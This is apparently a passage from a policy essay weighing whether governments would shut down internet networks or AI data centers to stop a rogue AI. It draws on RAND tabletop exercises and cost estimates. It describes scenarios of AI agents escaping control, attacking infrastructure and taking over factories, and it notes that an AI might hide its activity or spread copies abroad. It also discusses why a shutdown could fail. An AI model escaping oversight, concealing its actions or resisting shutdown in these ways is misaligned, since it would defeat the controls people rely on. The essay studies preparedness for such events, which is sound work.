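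In the first turn, a cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside human control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

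| Run | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

In every run, players wanted to shut down systems that might be infected and disconnect critical infrastructure to protect it, but they doubted that the government could do this. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that make and operate them, some of which are abroad. Some players wanted manufacturers to build shutdown switches into the machines, though two groups discussed what this would mean for security and civil rights.

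The players' other choices depended on who had attacked. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, and they could not do both. A few measures seemed sensible in either case, including isolating data centers that the attack might have compromised. Players who were unsure whether more attacks were coming leaned toward aggressive preventive measures, even if these were disruptive.

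They expected these emergency measures to have significant social and economic side effects, and they asked for estimates. So they had decided what they wanted to do before they knew how large those effects would be. Officials who order internet shutdowns often decide in the same order, but many never ask for an estimate.

The exercise is weak evidence of what a government would sacrifice. No player stood to lose money or an election. In RAND's synopsis of the first turn, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems, so the idea may have come from the designers. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, assuming nobody played twice. The second turn also answered the players' hardest question by confirming that AI was responsible. Players' doubts about whether the government could carry out a shutdown are more convincing, because the fourth group, made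 up entirely of officials, shared them.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), similarly concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off its electricity quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court, whereas Iran needed only one state-owned company to disconnect most of the country. The paper accepts that officials might ignore legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The problem is therefore greatest with a moderately dangerous system, which is probably the kind a government would face first.

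*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of RAND exercises in which officials faced a more awkward choice. Germany, the Netherlands and France each hosted one session, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and accepting the political and economic damage of acting against a national asset.

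The participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the danger. The threat was also milder than in the American exercise, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the state's stake in the company. But many governments now support AI companies, so a real cabinet would more likely be in this position than in the one RAND's American players faced.

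### RAND on a global internet shutdown

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also published by RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers last resorts against an AI system that has spread worldwide and threatens humanity, including shutting down the global internet. Vermeer concludes that without long preparation, a shutdown would do massive economic harm and endanger people's welfare, because finance, public safety and industrial control systems depend on the network.

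A shutdown would probably also be incomplete, because the internet has no central switch and many of the organisations that run it are outside the United States. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and remove it, and coordinate that work without the internet.

Vermeer looked only at measures with worldwide reach that the United States might carry out quickly and alone, and left out local ones such as cutting power to data centers. The conclusion therefore doesn't rule out a national shutdown, or one that several governments planned together.

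Iran and Russia could bear the losses from their shutdowns partly because they kept banks and other chosen services online. If a government shut down the internet to stop a dangerous AI system already running inside the country, the system might still be able to use any network left on for the banks. The government might then have to cut everything, which Iran did only briefly, in January 2026.

Officials also could not say in advance how long a shutdown against an AI threat would last. Gruetzemacher argues that they would need to remove the threat before relaxing the measures, or the danger could return almost in full. By contrast, an Iraqi minister who approves an exam shutdown knows it will last about two hours.

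### The case that the record carries over

Governments have accepted the largest economic losses when they thought their own rule was at stake. Iran's two shutdowns in 2026 cost an estimated 1.2–2.3% of annual GDP, and Myanmar's in 2021 cost perhaps 3.5%. In both countries, the rulers had reason to fear losing power. An AI system that took over infrastructure or disabled the army's communications would give any government, elected or not, the same fear. By Furman's estimate, the end of the AI boom would cost the United States a smaller share of GDP in its first year, less than half the lower estimate for Iran.

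Officials have also acted before they were sure of the danger, as in Kashmir in 2019 and against Fable 5 in June 2026. This willingness would matter with an AI threat, because a government that waited for proof that a system was dangerous might act too late.

Security officials, who seldom have to answer for economic losses, would probably lead the response to an AI attack, but they might not decide alone. RAND invited Treasury and Commerce officials to its exercise, and a real American committee would probably hear more about the economy than Uganda's security committee did in 2026.

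AI companies are preparing for forceful government action. An Axios report from October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), found that the industry's leading planners expected the Democrats to gain power in the midterm elections and to move fast to shut down AI after a catastrophe. This is only modest evidence that a shutdown is likely, because companies plan for bad outcomes that may never happen.

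The same planners thought politicians would have difficulty because slowing data center construction could damage an already fragile economy. People have also downloaded many open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, and an order to an AI company would not remove those copies.

### The case that it does not

Governments use internet shutdowns to take a tool away from their own citizens, whether protesters, rebels or voters, and usually keep some access for themselves. An order to close AI facilities would hit some of the richest companies in the world. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT was launched. Their executives can reach a president far more easily than the owner of an Iranian embroidery workshop can, and a fall in their share prices would also hurt millions of people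 with pensions and savings in the stock market.

The Taliban reversed their national internet shutdown after 48 hours, once ministries and banks in Kabul had stopped working. If closing data centers disrupted the American government's own work, officials might likewise press to reopen them, even if the danger remained.

AI also makes governments stronger. Armies and intelligence agencies use it, and a country that closed its data centers would lose that help while its rivals kept theirs. Governments that block services such as WhatsApp have rarely had to consider whether doing so could lose them a war. The American players in RAND's game worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis. Leaders who believe they are in a race with China might conclude that closing AI facilities was a greater risk to their own power than keeping them open.

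An AI threat may also be harder to recognize than a crowd in a square. Colgan and colleagues note that an AI system might conceal what it was doing, or that officials might not agree in time that it had escaped control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The developer would often know the most about the danger and also have the most to lose by reporting it. If officials never agree that they face a threat, they will not decide what losses to accept to stop it.

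Most of the long and expensive shutdowns took place under authoritarian governments. The rulers of Iran and Myanmar did not have to defend their decisions in an independent court or a free election. India's government did, but it placed most of the losses on small regions.

This objection applies more to the United States than to China, the other country with many leading AI companies. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2009, China's government kept the region of more than 20 million people almost entirely offline for about ten months. But Xinjiang's economy was a small part of China's, so this example has the same limits as the one from Kashmir.

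### The decision inequality applied to AI

The inequality used for internet shutdowns compares the ruling group's gain in safety with its share of the national loss. If that share rises from a tenth to a half because the group owns or depends on AI companies, the reduction in risk must be five times as large to justify the loss.

The gain could also be larger. A shutdown during protests might lower a ruler's risk of losing power by a few percentage points. Stopping an AI system that was about to bring down the state could lower it by far more, in which case almost any economic loss would be worth accepting. The ruling group's greater losses would matter most if officials thought the danger was real but small.

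An elected government may care about losses to the whole country, not only to its supporters. Suppose an AI disaster would cost the United States a tenth of a year's GDP, about $3.4 trillion. The government should then act if doing so costs less than $3.4 trillion multiplied by the reduction in the probability of disaster. If the disaster would also kill a million people, that would add about $13 trillion to the harm, since American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations.

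| Act | Assumed loss | Fall in risk needed, economic harm only | Fall in risk needed, with a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model for a few weeks | $1 billion | 0.03 points | 0.006 points |
| Close AI data centers | $170 billion | 5 points | 1 point |
| Cut national networks for a month | $690 billion | 20 points | 4 points |

The loss figure for the model is invented. The data center figure is Furman's estimate for the first year after the boom ends, and it is probably too low because it leaves out the services that would stop. The network figure applies Rajasthan's 25% fall in activity to the whole country for 30 days.

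On these assumptions, a government should withdraw a model even if it thinks doing so has only a tiny chance of preventing a disaster. This is consistent with how quickly American officials acted in June. A government would need much more confidence to justify closing data centers. If a closure had only a 50% chance of working because copies of the system might be running abroad, the disaster would have to be at least 10% likely to justify it on economic grounds alone. The British government objects to a national kill switch essentially because it thinks the chance of success would be too low.

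As with internet shutdowns, whether a government would accept similar losses depends on the size of a risk that nobody can measure well. An official who distrusts AI companies might put the risk at 10%, while one who fears falling behind China might put it near zero.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they expect its harm to be manageable, and recommends that governments prepare food, medicine and power supplies in advance to limit that harm. For accidents that involve no hostile system, Gruetzemacher also suggests automatic cut-offs similar to those that halt trading when share prices collapse. A government would then accept the possible loss when it installed the cut-off, and nobody would have to order a shutdown during the emergency.

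### The lockdowns of 2020

In 2020, democracies restricted their own economies on a scale that no internet shutdown has matched. To slow the spread of Covid-19, governments closed shops, restaurants and schools and told people to stay at home. National statistics agencies give these approximate changes in GDP for the year:

| Country | Change in GDP, 2020 | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | −11% | National Statistics Institute |
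| United Kingdom | −10% | Office for National Statistics |
| Italy | −9% | Istat |
| France | −7.5% | INSEE |
| Germany | −4% | Destatis |
| United States | −2% | Bureau of Economic Analysis |

India is the most useful comparison because it is the democracy with the most internet shutdowns. In March 2020 its government announced a national lockdown with about four hours' notice. GDP from April to June was about 24% lower than a year earlier, according to the national statistics office. The government had kept its internet shutdowns local, which limited their cost to the country as a whole, but it accepted a far larger loss in response to a nationwide threat.

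Britain's government continued its COVID-19 lockdown after seeing an official estimate of the economic damage, as Iran's government did with its internet shutdowns in 2026. On April 14, 2020, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, published a scenario in which GDP fell by 35% in the second quarter. Two days later, ministers extended the lockdown by at least three weeks. GDP actually fell by about 20%. Ministers imposed two more lockdowns in England over the following winter, when they knew much more about the cost. The virus was not about to bring down the government, so a threat to citizens' lives can be enough for a government to accept large economic losses.

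The GDP figures overstate what governments chose to give up, because many people would have stayed at home anyway. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare neighbouring American areas with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that drop. Another group compared bank customers in Denmark, which locked down, with those in Sweden, which left most businesses open. Spending fell by about 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden.

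If legal orders caused the same share of Britain's economic loss as Goolsbee and Syverson found they caused of the fall in visits to American businesses, they cost Britain about 1.2% of GDP, the same as the lower estimate for Iran's shutdowns in 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because Britain's rules were strict and lasted for months. But ministers thought they were accepting a very large loss, and that belief matters more than the actual cost when judging their willingness.

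Covid-19 was also much easier to recognise as a threat than a dangerous AI system might be. Hospitals were filling up and governments published daily death counts. British ministers had watched the epidemic overwhelm northern Italy, yet they still hesitated to impose a lockdown. The UK's public inquiry concluded in November 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave.

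Covid lockdowns were also easier politically, because no company owned the virus or earned money from it. In a YouGov poll, 93% of Britons supported the first lockdown. An order to close data centers would face opposition from some of the most valuable companies in the world, whose experts could dispute that there was any danger. A Democratic congressional aide told Axios that the parties had cooperated during Covid and the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, though, Congress was mostly spending money to rescue businesses, whereas an order to close data centers would shut businesses down.

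The internet also made the lockdowns bearable by letting office staff work from home, shops take orders online and teachers give lessons by video. People could still do all of this if a government withdrew an AI model. Closing shared data centers would stop some of it, and cutting the networks would stop nearly all of it. The lockdowns are a poor guide to whether a democracy would cut its own networks, because in 2020 no government had to ask people to give up the office and the internet at the same time.
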